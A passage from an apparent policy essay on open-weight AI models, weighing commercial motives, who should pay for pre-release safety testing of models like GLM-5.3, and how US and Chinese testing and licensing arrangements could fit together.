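Companies that support open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run these models, and Thinking Machines charges customers to fine-tune them. We don't have to rely on Anthropic alone for evidence of GLM-5.3's abilities, because its findings broadly matched CAISI's. Commercial motives matter more when deciding on rules, because an expensive compulsory test would be a minor cost for a company with a large safety team but could stop a small open-weight developer from publishing at all. Governments could avoid much of this problem by paying for the tests themselves and setting the threshold high enough to exempt small developers.

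The US and China have started talks on AI safety, and each has part of what a common system would need. If China adopts the draft, it would have a licensing step at which officials could require a test. The US has a body that can test these models, but it assessed Z.AI's last two models only after anyone could download them.
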